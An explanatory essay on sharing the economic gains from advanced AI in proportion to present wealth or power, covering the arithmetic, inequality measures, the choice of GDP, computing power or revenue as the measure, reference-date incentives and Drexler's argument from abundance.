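# Sharing the gains from AI in proportion to present wealth and power

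## What it means to share gains in proportion to present wealth

Sharing in proportion to present wealth is one rule for dividing the new wealth that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may create. Under this rule, a country that holds a fifth of the world's wealth today would receive a fifth of whatever AI adds. Every country would grow richer, and each would keep its present share of the world's wealth. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the technology theorist Eric Drexler (2018) sketched such a world when describing how AI could end poverty "while preserving relative wealth". Governments could instead divide the gains equally among all people, or let whoever builds the AI keep everything.

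Some versions of the rule share gains in proportion to power, such as military or technological strength, instead of wealth. The arithmetic is the same, and wealth is easier to measure, so the definitions below use wealth.

### Terms, formula and a worked example

The gains are the wealth that advanced AI adds to what the parties already hold. A party is any state, company or person that receives a share. In this section the parties are countries. A rule for dividing gains among countries does not determine how each country divides its share at home, so a country may gain a great deal while some of its citizens gain nothing.

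A baseline is the situation used to measure gains or calculate shares. Here it is what each country holds just before the gains arrive. An outcome is a Pareto improvement on the baseline if it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Whether an outcome qualifies can depend on the baseline. If a country doubles its wealth under a sharing agreement but could have tripled it alone, it is better off than it was before, but worse off than it would have been without the agreement.

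Suppose that party *i* holds wealth xᵢ and that all parties together hold X. The party's share of present wealth is wᵢ = xᵢ / X. If AI adds gains of G, the proportional rule gives the party wᵢG, so that it ends with

xᵢ + wᵢG = xᵢ(1 + G / X).

The term in brackets is the same for every party, so the rule multiplies every holding by the same factor, the new total divided by the old total. A party that starts with nothing therefore gets nothing. The formula gives an absurd result for people whose debts exceed their assets, because it multiplies their net debt, so anyone applying the rule to individuals would need a separate provision for them.

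In a simple example, countries A, B and C hold 60, 30 and 10 units of wealth and have 10, 30 and 60 inhabitants. Their total wealth then grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. Vietnamese incomes rose by nearly this much, about eightfold, over thirty years, according to Naked Capitalism's *Income Inequality in a Globalising World* (2016). Under the proportional rule, A receives 540 of the 900 units gained, B receives 270 and C receives 90, which leaves them with 600, 300 and 100.

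Dividing the gains equally per head instead gives each of the 100 inhabitants 9 units. A receives 90, B 270 and C 540, so the countries end with 150, 300 and 550. B gets the same amount under either rule because it has 30 per cent of both the people and the wealth. C now has the largest total, but inhabitants of A still have 15 units on average, compared with about 9 in C. If A takes all the gains, the countries end with 960, 30 and 10.

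### Grandfathering

The proportional rule is a form of grandfathering, which means letting past or present holdings decide what a party receives under a new arrangement. The word comes from voting laws in the southern United States. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, prohibited racial discrimination in voting, and Southern states later used literacy tests and poll taxes to keep Black citizens from registering. The tests also threatened poor white voters, many of whom could not read. NCpedia's *Grandfather Clause* explains that North Carolina dealt with this in 1900 by excusing from its literacy test any man who could vote on 1 January 1867, or whose lineal ancestor could. Very few Black men could vote at that date, because there was not yet a federal ban on racial discrimination in voting, so the clause could favour white voters without mentioning race.

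Oklahoma followed with its own grandfather clause in 1910. More than 55,000 Black people lived there in 1900, and only 57 of them came from states that had allowed Black men to vote in 1867, according to a count that Alan Greenblatt cites in Texas Public Radio's *The Racial History Of The 'Grandfather Clause'*. The Supreme Court struck down the Oklahoma clause in 1915, in *Guinn v. United States*. The sociologist and civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois (1915), in *The Grandfather Clause*, described such clauses as "establishing hereditary privilege". The Oklahoma legislature responded to the ruling with a new law that automatically registered everyone on the 1914 rolls, nearly all of them white, and gave Black citizens less than two weeks to register. The new law, which in effect moved the reference date, stood until 1939.

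In everyday English the word has since lost its racial meaning. It now covers almost any case in which existing holders keep an advantage when the rules change, and regulators use it for a method of handing out permits and quotas. In an emissions trading system, for example, a government issues a limited number of tradable allowances to pollute, which it can sell or give away. When it gives them away, it often goes by each company's emissions in some past year or period. ICAP's *Allocation*, a guide from an international partnership on carbon markets, notes that this tends to make a scheme easier to pass politically. For one US air pollution programme, the Environmental Protection Agency used each existing power unit's heat input over five past years, together with its emissions record (EPA, 2017). The European Union also began by giving most carbon permits away according to past performance.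 It counted only performance before 2005 because a later date would have let companies raise production to win more permits, as Resources for the Future's *The Ten-Year Rule* explains. The EU now gives free permits to industry by a benchmark, the average emissions per unit of product at the most efficient tenth of plants, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*.

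Sharing gains in proportion to present wealth is closer to grandfathered pollution permits than to the grandfather clauses in voting law. A company with twice the past emissions received roughly twice the allowances, whereas the voting clauses only determined whether a man could vote. But a pollution cap fixes total emissions, often at less than the companies emitted before, so grandfathering divides a burden among them. With AI, the parties would be dividing an increase, and nobody needs a share of it just to carry on as before.

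### The no-loss floor, the proportional rule and the market

A proposal that AI should leave everyone's position intact can mean at least three things, and people often shift between them. It may mean a no-loss floor, a guarantee that no party ends up with less than it has now. It may mean the proportional rule. Or it may mean only that governments should let existing property rights and markets determine who gets what.

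The no-loss floor does not imply the proportional rule. It requires only that each party's part of the gains is zero or more. In the example, the proportional division, which gives A, B and C 540, 270 and 90 units, meets this condition. So do equal amounts per head, which give them 90, 270 and 540, and so does giving all 900 units to A. All three divisions are Pareto improvements on the baseline, even the last, because A is better off and B and C are no worse off. The floor forbids taking any of C's 10 units, but it provides no reason to give C 90 more units rather than none or 540.

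A government that argues "we will accept no loss, therefore we must keep our share" is confusing an amount with a percentage. The mistake is easy to make when both are the same number. A holds 60 of the present 100 units of wealth, or 60 per cent. Once total wealth has grown to 1,000 units, the floor guarantees A only its original 60 units, which are now 6 per cent of the total, while the proportional rule guarantees it 600 units, ten times as much.

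The inference does hold in the other direction. As long as the gains are positive, the proportional rule leaves every party that holds something with more than it had, so it satisfies the floor. But the floor protects only the quantity it is set for. If A takes all the gains, C keeps its 10 units of wealth but falls from a tenth of the total to a hundredth, and it may be able to buy less of anything in fixed supply that countries bid for, such as land.

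Property and markets alone guarantee neither the floor nor the proportional rule, because new wealth would go to the owners of whatever AI makes more valuable. The holdings of companies with computer chips and data centres might multiply many times over, while land values barely changed and workers whose skills AI could replace lost income. A market would reproduce the proportional rule only if all parties owned much the same mix of assets and skills, so that price changes multiplied everyone's wealth by about the same factor.

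Past growth has not reliably raised everyone's income in the same proportion. Martin Ravallion (2018), in *What might explain today's conflicting narratives on global inequality?*, compared 144 pairs of household surveys from developing countries. Relative inequality, which depends on the ratios between incomes, rose in about half of the cases. Its link with growth was weak, so growth was close to proportional on average but often far from it in a particular country. The departures from proportional growth were larger between countries. Bosmans, Decancq and Decoster (2011), in *The evolution of global inequality*, sorted the world's population by the average income of their countries in 1980 and followed the groups to 2009. Income per head grew by nearly 9 per cent a year in the poorest fifth and by 1.6 per cent in the richest. All these economies had taxes, subsidies and trade barriers,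 so the figures don't show what markets would do without intervention. They do show that growth does not by default multiply everyone's income by the same factor.

### Relative and absolute inequality

Under the proportional rule, A holds six times as much as C both before and after the gains arrive, but the gap between them grows from 50 units to 500. Whether inequality has risen depends on whether it is measured by the ratio or the gap.

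In his classic 1976 analysis, the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm distinguished relative inequality, which depends on the ratios between holdings, from absolute inequality, which depends on the differences between them. Multiplying every holding by the same positive number does not change a relative measure, so I(x) = I(αx) for any positive α, where I(x) is the inequality of a list of holdings x. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) calls this condition scale independence. An absolute measure stays the same when the same amount is added to every holding.

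The best-known relative measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all holdings are equal and approaches 1 when one party among many holds everything. For *n* parties with average holding μ, it is the sum of the differences between every pair of holdings, with each pair counted twice, divided by 2n²μ. A and B differ by 30 units, A and C by 50, and B and C by 20, which adds up to 100, or 200 with each pair counted twice. Dividing by 2 × 9 × 33.3 gives 0.33. The proportional rule multiplies both the differences and the average by ten, so the coefficient stays at 0.33. The absolute Gini, which leaves out the division by the average, rises tenfold, from about 11 to about 111.

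This calculation counts each country once. Counting each inhabitant once, on the simplifying assumption that wealth is equal inside each country, gives other figures:

| Division of the gains | Total held by A, B, C | Held per person in A, B, C | Gini, counting countries | Gini, counting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gains | 60, 30, 10 | 6, 1, 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Proportional rule | 600, 300, 100 | 60, 10, 1.7 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
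| Equal amount per head | 150, 300, 550 | 15, 10, 9.2 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| A takes everything | 960, 30, 10 | 96, 1, 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The proportional rule changes neither version of the coefficient. Under other rules, the choice between counting countries and counting people matters a good deal, as the row for equal amounts per head shows. It matters in real statistics too. Ravallion (2004), in *Competing Concepts of Inequality in the Globalization Debate*, showed that inequality between countries had risen since about 1980 if every country counted equally, but had been falling since the mid-1970s if countries were weighted by population.

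A constant Gini coefficient is also a weaker condition than the proportional rule, which keeps each party's share the same. The coefficient measures the overall pattern of inequality, regardless of who holds what. If A ended with 100 units and C with 600, it would again be 0.33, although the richest and poorest countries would have changed places.

Economists mostly use relative measures of inequality, which don't change when everyone's wealth is multiplied by the same factor. Some have treated this scale independence as a technicality, which ensures that inequality does not depend on whether wealth is counted in dollars or cents. Bosmans and colleagues reject this defence, and they seem to be right. Unlike a switch from dollars to cents, which can be handled by fixing the unit, a tenfold increase in real wealth makes people richer, so someone has to decide which division of the increase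 counts as neutral.

In their example, four people have incomes of 100, 200, 300 and 400, and there are 1,000 more units to divide. On the relative view, inequality stays the same if everyone's income doubles, to 200, 400, 600 and 800. On the absolute view, it stays the same if each person gets 250 more, which makes 350, 450, 550 and 650. On a view halfway between the two, it stays the same if incomes become 275, 425, 575 and 725. Anyone who picks a measure of inequality therefore also picks a way of sharing growth that leaves measured inequality unchanged. For relative measures, this is the proportional rule.

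Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist". He also proposed "centrist" measures, which rise when all incomes grow by the same factor and fall when everyone receives the same amount. Centrist measures therefore rise under the proportional rule, as absolute ones do, though perhaps not by as much. The political labels suit a growing economy but reverse when incomes fall. Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp (2017), in *Global Inequality*, illustrate this with the British sailors at Invergordon who in 1931 opposed a pay cut of one shilling a day because it would be a bigger proportionate cut for them than for their officers.

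Both concepts lead to judgements that many people find hard to accept. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues point out that if everyone's income doubles, the richest person may buy two yachts instead of one and the poorest two chickens instead of one, but a relative measure will show no change. Absolute measures can miss changes in relative wealth. If A, B and C each received 300 of the 900 units, they would end with 360, 330 and 310. The gap between A and C would still be 50, so an absolute measure would show no change, even though C had gone from a sixth of A's wealth to nearly nine tenths of it.

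Surveys have found no consensus on whether proportional gains increase inequality. Ravallion reported in 2018 that, of 460 Georgetown University students he surveyed, 56 per cent called incomes of 2, 4 and 6 more unequal than incomes of 1, 2 and 3, which are the same incomes before doubling. In a Twitter poll, 48 per cent agreed and 45 per cent saw no difference. Earlier experiments, also with students, found that between 40 and 60 per cent think about inequality in absolute terms. None of these groups was a random sample of any population. The questions also involved small multiples, and Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues cite some evidence that people pay more attention to absolute differences as incomes rise. If so, after a tenfold increase, fewer people than now might think that proportional gains leave inequality unchanged.

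Two people can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether inequality rose. Between 1988 and 2008 the relative Gini coefficient for incomes worldwide fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.71, while the absolute version, which Ravallion scaled to start at the same value, rose to 0.90. The poorest 5 per cent had gained about 7 cents a day per person and the richest 1 per cent almost 70 dollars. Joshua Greenstein noted in Developing Economics' *Unequal Inequalities Revisited* (2017) that India had grown faster than the United States in percentage terms for two decades while the gap in income per head widened. If India kept growing at 5 per cent a year and the United States at 1.5 per cent, the gap would keep widening for more than thirty years before it began to close.

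The concept one prefers also affects how much one expects growth to help the poor. Ravallion estimated in 2004 what growth of 2 per cent a year would do to the poverty gap in developing countries, a measure of how many people live below the poverty line and how far below it they are. The gap would shrink by 4.6 per cent a year if all incomes grew at the same rate, and by 23 per cent if everyone instead gained the same amount of money. Ravallion called such calculations fanciful unless someone could show how to bring about the second kind of growth. The difference is similar in the example, where an inhabitant of C, who starts with 0.17 units, ends with 1.7 under the proportional rule and with 9.2 if the gains go equally to each person.

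## Measuring present position by GDP, AI capability or market share

The proportional rule gives party *i* the fraction xᵢ / X of the gains, where x can be measured in dollars, computer chips or customers. Nobody has a definite share until the parties choose this quantity, which is the measure of present position. It need not match the form in which the gains arrive. Governments could set shares by economic output and pay them out as money, computing time or access to AI models.

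### Shares under different measures

The table below shows gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, in two columns. The column at market prices converts each currency at the exchange rate, while the column at purchasing power parity adjusts for what the currency buys at home. All figures are percentages of the world total, except those in the revenue column, which covers only eight companies.

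| Party | GDP, market prices (2026, projected) | GDP, purchasing power (2025) | AI computing power (2025–26) | AI revenue, eight companies (2026) | Population (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.7 | 14.6 | 75 | 91 | 4.3 |
| China | 16.7 | 19.6 | 15 | 9 | 17.5 |
| European Union | over 4.3 (Germany alone) | 11.4 (euro area) | under 5 | 0 | 4.5 (euro area) |
| India | 3.6 | 8.2 | part of the other 5 | 0 | 18.2 |
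| Low-income countries | under 4.5 | 4.5 | part of the other 5 | 0 | 20.0 |

The market-price shares are based on International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections from October 2025, as reported in Bursa's *Emerging Markets Set to Drive Global Economy* and Farming Portal's *The World's Largest Economies in 2026*. The purchasing-power and population figures come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Its euro area figures cover 21 countries, so they understate the share of the 27-member EU. The low-income group covers 58 economies, including Nigeria and Bangladesh. Prices in these economies are low, so the group's share is smaller at market prices than at purchasing power.

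The computing figures come from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI. For revenue, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The revenue column includes only these eight companies, so it shows zero for every country except the United States and China.

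If the gains came to $100 trillion, the United States would receive about $15 trillion if they were divided by GDP at purchasing power parity and $91 trillion if they were divided by AI revenue. India would receive $8 trillion by GDP and nothing by AI revenue. China's share varies less, but it would get twice as much by GDP as by AI revenue. Each government can find a measure that suits it, and none of the measures is obviously wrong.

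A promise to preserve everyone's relative position can therefore preserve it by only one measure. If world output grew tenfold and the parties divided the increase in proportion to computing power, the United States' share of world output, measured at purchasing power parity, would rise from 15 per cent to 69 per cent. India's would fall from 8 per cent to at most 5 per cent, even if India received the whole share of the increase due to countries outside the United States, China and the EU.

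### GDP

An advantage of GDP is that statistical agencies already publish it for nearly every country under international standards. But which country ranks first depends on whether GDP is converted at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity. For 2026, Statistics Times (2026) puts the United States $11.2 trillion ahead of China by the first method and China 11.7 trillion international dollars ahead by the second.

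GDP adjusted for purchasing power is the better guide to how people live, since a haircut in Delhi costs much less than one in Boston, while GDP at market exchange rates better shows what a country can buy abroad, such as chips or oil. The IMF uses purchasing power to average growth rates across countries and market exchange rates to add up government budgets, and its formula for members' quotas blends the two. A rule for sharing AI gains should probably use purchasing power if it is meant to preserve living standards, and market exchange rates if it is meant to preserve power over other countries.

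Neither version measures wealth, which is what a party owns at a given moment. GDP measures a year's production, and a country can produce a great deal while foreigners own many of its factories.

Recorded GDP can also change when the economy has not. Nigeria recently revised its accounts to include more of its digital and informal economy, which raised its recorded GDP for 2019 by 40.8 per cent. A revision of that size would raise a country's share of world GDP from about 0.8 per cent to Nigeria's present 1.1 per cent. Nigeria had good statistical reasons for the change, but a country whose share of the gains depended on its GDP would also have a financial reason to revise it upward. Even routine updates can matter. The IMF's October 2025 projection put India's 2026 output at $4.5 trillion, fourth in the world. A later projection, reported by Outlook Business, put it at $4.15 trillion, behind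 the United Kingdom. If the world total were unchanged, the difference would cost India about $280 billion of every $100 trillion gained.

Some poor countries have no usable GDP figure. The IMF leaves out Syria from 2011 onward and Eritrea from 2020, and its latest actual figures for the Central African Republic are from 2019. Under the bare formula, a party without data would get no share, just like one that starts with nothing.

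The main objection to using GDP to divide the gains from AI is that it lags behind AI strength. The United States has three quarters of the world's AI computing power but about a quarter of world economic output at market prices. A government that expects to lead in AI would give up a lot by accepting shares based on last year's GDP.

### Chips, models and use

AI capability can mean the chips a party has, the quality of its models or how widely people use them. Even if it means chips, a party's share depends on how one counts them. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their computing power because many of its chips are weaker models, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025, based on the location of large clusters, put China at 15 per cent. Its estimate for the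 end of that year, based on ownership and excluding smuggled chips, gave Chinese companies just over 5 per cent. These estimates cover different dates and different sets of chips, so they don't contradict one another, but sharing the gains in proportion to them would give China anything from a twentieth to nearly a fifth, depending on which one was used.

Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That middle figure would be about a third of China's computing power. Researchers at a Georgetown University centre have studied ways to verify where chips are, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses these as a tool against smuggling. Owners of smuggled chips have reason to hide them today, but would want them counted if the chips earned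 them a share of the gains. The United States would then have to decide whether chips smuggled in violation of its export controls could count in China's favour.

If the parties are companies, the owner of computing power can also differ from its user. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. A rule based on ownership would credit this computing power to the companies that supply it, while a rule based on use would credit it to OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI tracks ownership and use in separate databases (*AI Chip Users Documentation*).

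China is much closer to the United States in model quality than in computing power. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models on sale to the public. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a progress index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, now scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models. With a small fraction of America's computing power, China was therefore about three months behind the best public American models and three months ahead of the best American open-weight ones.

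The lag differs on other tests. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the gap in cyber capability at six to seven months. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last well ahead of Fable 5.2.

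A 93-day lag cannot go straight into the formula, because it is not a fraction of anything. The proportional rule makes sense only for quantities such as dollars or chips, where zero means none and twice the number means twice as much. Benchmark index scores have no natural zero, so they do not qualify. If China and the United States divided gains in proportion to their scores of 337 and 368, China would get 48 per cent. Adding 1,000 points to both scores would leave the ranking and the gap unchanged but raise China's share to 49 per cent. Dividing gains in proportion to the computing power in the table, 15 to 75, would give China 17 per cent.

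AI capability is also hard to assign to countries when a model's weights are open. India can download and run the Chinese model Kimi, so it is unclear why China alone should get credit for it. Chips are easier to assign because they have an owner and a location.

Another option is to count the computing power used to train each model. Most outsiders have to estimate this, and Jared Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Shares based on the public estimates would have given Anthropic too much. The measure would also reward waste, since a developer that found a way to train an equally good model with less computing power would lose part of its share. backslashN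 (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, drew the related conclusion that international agreements based on monitoring computing power may miss models that need little of it.

Direct tests of ability avoid this problem, but they are becoming less reliable. The evaluation group METR reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

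Measuring position by AI use favours yet another set of parties. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, noted that India was OpenAI's second-largest market and suggested that this gives it bargaining power despite its lack of frontier AI. Yet a large market can also mean dependence on a foreign supplier, so a share based on use would not clearly track power. It would also need a unit of measurement, such as the token, the short piece of text by which AI companies bill. But Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that the same sentence contains different numbers of tokens in different models and languages, so counting tokens would give users of some languages a larger share for the same content.

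### Revenue and market value

Revenue is in dollars and has a true zero, so it suits the formula better than an index score. It also reflects what customers pay for, but it mixes popularity with price. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese models' share of its traffic rose from about 20 per cent in June 2025 to 48 per cent a year later, according to Bloomberg figures that the asset manager Evli cites. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and its users may be unusually keen on cheap models. Even so, if Chinese companies get nearly half of OpenRouter's traffic but only a tenth of their American rivals' revenue, they must be charging much less or selling little elsewhere.

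Accounting choices also affect these measurements. Evli puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July 2026 and OpenAI's at $40 billion in August. But Epoch AI notes that when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own cut. Part of Anthropic's lead therefore comes from bookkeeping. Assigning revenue to countries is harder still. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinational companies transfer software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries and record profits there. A rule based on company accounts could therefore send a share of the gains to a tax haven.

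Using market share, the fraction of all sales that goes to one seller, also requires choosing which market to count. Nvidia controls over 80 per cent of the market for AI accelerators, according to MUFG, and Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips. Either could claim most of the gains if they were divided according to market share in its own step of production.

A company's stock-market value is what investors think its future profits are worth. This makes it an odd measure of present position, because it already includes a forecast of the gains from AI. If a rule entitled a company to a share of the gains for every dollar of market value, investors would pay more for its stock once the rule was announced, and the higher price would entitle the company to a larger share of the gains.

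It is also unclear whose position a company's market value would represent. An American company may have shareholders in Norway and Japan, data centres in Ireland and a supplier in Taiwan. Its home government can tax and regulate it but does not own it. If the rule credits the whole company to the United States, foreign shareholders lose their part unless the gains pass through the company. Crediting each shareholder instead would leave the United States with less than the importance of its companies suggests.

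*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows how much it matters, outside the two leading countries, whether positions are counted by company headquarters or by where the activity takes place. Liu and Turobov divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which of these each country occupied. Companies headquartered in Switzerland held nine positions, but only one activity took place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies held one position, while Vietnam's territory hosted four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a factory by itself gives a government control.

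### The reference date

The parties also have to choose a reference date for the measure. The date matters little for a quantity that changes slowly. The United States had about a fifth of world GDP at purchasing power parity in 1992 and still had 14.6 per cent in 2025, according to EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), a paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisers. AI computing power changes much faster. In data published by the Federal Reserve (2026), China and the United States were about level in January 2020, but by May 2025 American clusters had five times the computing power of Chinese ones. The Chinese figures are lower bounds, but China's true 2025 total would have to be five times the reported figure to match the American one. If the two countries alone divided the gains by computing power, moving the reference date from 2020 to 2025 would cut China's share from about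 a half to a sixth.

A model's relative position can change over much shorter intervals. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 when it appeared on 23 October 2026, three points behind the leading model. Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

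If position is measured at a past date, parties can no longer raise their share by, for example, building more chips. The European Union chose a past date for its carbon permits for the same reason. But parties can still revise old statistics, and each will argue for the date that suits it best. Parties that anticipate the rule also still have an incentive to build up their position early. A government that expects a treaty in 2030 to use figures from 2028, for instance, has reason to start now.

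A measurement taken at a past date becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimates, in a data insight listed in its *AI chips*, that the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a single year. A count from the start of that year would leave out more than three fifths of the capacity at its end, and newcomers would get nothing for what they built during the year.

If the parties instead announce a future date for the measurement, each has an incentive to inflate its position before then. Suppose countries A, B and C hold 60, 30 and 10 units and will divide gains of 900 in proportion. If C adds one unit before the measurement, it will hold 11 of 101 units, and its share of the gains will rise from 90 to about 98. If A adds the unit instead, its share will rise by less than 4. Either country would profit even if the unit cost several times its normal price, but the smallest party has the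 strongest incentive.

The effort is largely wasted when everyone does it. Suppose that two countries have 50 units each, compete for the same gains of 900, and can buy more units at a price of 1. A country that buys *s* units while its rival buys *r* receives

900(50 + s) / (100 + s + r) − s.

Each does best to keep buying until one more unit brings in only what it costs. If both buy the same amount, they stop at 175 units each. Together they spend 350 of the 900 units they hoped to gain, possibly by borrowing against them, and each still gets half. This assumes the extra units have no other use. Buying chips that also do useful work would waste less, while buying them only for an inspection would waste nearly all the spending.

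The parties' tactics before the measurement date would depend on the measure. If it were GDP, countries could borrow to raise output for a year, bring forward a statistical revision, or prop up their currencies if GDP is converted at market exchange rates. If it were computing power, they could hoard chips, keep obsolete ones plugged in and try to stop rivals from buying. American export controls already affect how much computing power China has, and tying shares of the gains to computing power would give the US government another reason to keep them. If it were use, companies could give their models away. Averaging over several years weakens all these tactics, because one exceptional year counts for only a fifth of a five-year average.

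Updating shares regularly would spread the contest over time instead of ending it. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, adjusted its members' shares as their telephone traffic changed. With AI, a country that built its first large data centre in 2032 could earn a bigger share in 2033, which would be impossible if shares had been fixed at an earlier date. A last-minute purchase would be worth less because no single count would decide everything. But parties would have an incentive to inflate their figures before every count, and a party's share would shrink if it stopped building.

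That last effect is a serious drawback if the measure is AI capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan responded that he was eager to work on shared measures for such pacing. A rule that updated shares by capability would reward whichever company crossed the limit first. GDP at purchasing power parity, averaged over several past years, would create much less of this incentive. But it would give the countries that lead in AI a far smaller share than any measure of AI would.

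## Why powerful states and owners might accept the rule

A country that leads in AI might refuse to share the gains by GDP, or to share them at all. Supporters of the proportional rule can reply that powerful parties would accept it, because it makes them richer without letting anyone overtake them. The parties here are mostly states, but the argument also covers companies and wealthy people. It has four steps:

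1. An agreement needs the consent of every party that could block it or go alone.
2. Such a party consents only if it expects to do at least as well with the agreement as without it.
3. It also cares about its rank and will resist a division that lets rivals catch up.
4. The proportional rule makes it richer and leaves its rank unchanged, so it can accept.

The argument has a gap between its second and fourth steps. The rule makes a party richer than it is today, but a party that could go it alone will compare the rule with what it would get alone. One possible answer is that, with enough growth, powerful parties would stop caring much about the difference. Drexler made this case in the 2018 talk and worked out the numbers in a 2024 essay with the same title.

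### Drexler's argument from abundance

In the talk, Drexler expected AI to automate almost any human task, including AI research, and so to expand production enormously. Poverty could then end without changing anyone's rank in wealth. The billionaires would "remain on top, and build starships", and the global poor would stay at the bottom with only orbital spacecraft. He added that he was serious. He wanted policies that would make the rural poor well off and that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires could all accept. He thought it would be harder to preserve relative status while also limiting oppression, because people with great resources tend to use them at others' expense.

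Drexler asked for "some reasonable division of gains" without proposing a formula. He gave preserving relative wealth as his example of what abundance would allow.

Drexler imagined two parties that each hold half of one unit of resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of it, that party ends with 1.35 units and the other drops from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, a party left with only 10 per cent has 100 units, 200 times what it had before, so the other's greed no longer makes it poorer. Drexler also argued that trying to take nearly everything would provoke opposition, and that the losses from a conflict could easily exceed what the greedy party hoped to win. He concluded that each party does best by aiming for an outcome that the others regard as reasonably fair.

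### Logarithmic utility and thousandfold growth

Drexler measures the value of resources to a party, their utility, on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling then adds the same amount of utility, whether it takes a person from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. If the world's resources grow by a factor *g* and a party's share of them changes from s₀ to s₁, its utility rises by

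ln(g s₁ / s₀) = ln g + ln(s₁ / s₀),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the value of growth at a constant share, which is what the proportional rule offers. The second is the value of a change in share. The table applies the formula to a party that starts with half of everything. The last column assumes that a party which tries for 90 per cent and fails is left with what it has today.

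| Growth of total resources | Utility gained by keeping 50% | Utility gained by taking 90% | Difference | Highest chance of failure worth risking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.59 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 0.59 | 8% |

If the total grows a thousandfold, a party that keeps its half share gains about 6.9 in log utility, and raising its share to 90 per cent adds only ln 1.8, or about 0.59. The larger share would add the same amount if the total grew by only half. If neither option carries any risk, a party therefore has as much reason to take the 90 per cent in a world a thousand times richer as in today's.

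Drexler concedes this in a footnote. He replies that most people would be far more eager to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million, even though a logarithmic measure values the two doublings equally. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on the situation of the person judging it, and that decision-makers will be judging from their present situation.

He is probably right about most people's personal consumption. Governments are a harder case because they can spend a second hundred trillion dollars on weapons or influence abroad, whose value depends on what rivals have. Judging the windfall from today's perspective also creates a problem. Once the windfall arrives, its owner may want the next doubling as much as people now want to double $100,000. A party that found an agreement generous beforehand could then want to reopen it.

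Growth does matter when trying for a larger share is risky. If the total grows by half, a party can accept up to a 59 per cent chance of failure in trying for 90 per cent of it. With thousandfold growth, the limit falls to 8 per cent, because failure would mean missing out on that growth. If failure also destroyed nine tenths of what the party has now, the limits would be about 18 and 6 per cent. Drexler's case is therefore stronger as an argument about risk than about the small value of an extra share.

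The argument for accepting the rule works only if the parties settle the whole expansion at once, as Drexler stresses. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. A party that contests a single doubling, and would lose only that doubling if it failed, can accept a 46 per cent chance of failure. The parties would also have to believe in the growth before it came. In 2018 Drexler thought policymakers could not seriously discuss such prospects. He suggested that people outside government prepare draft agreements for use once events had discredited the old assumptions.

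Even if all this is right, it does not support proportional shares in particular. If powerful parties care little about extra shares, they could also accept less than a proportional share. Country A in the earlier example, which holds 60 per cent of the wealth, would lose the same 0.59 if its share of the total fell from 60 per cent to 33. Anyone who thinks 0.59 is too little to fight over should think so here too, even though A would be giving up nearly half its share.

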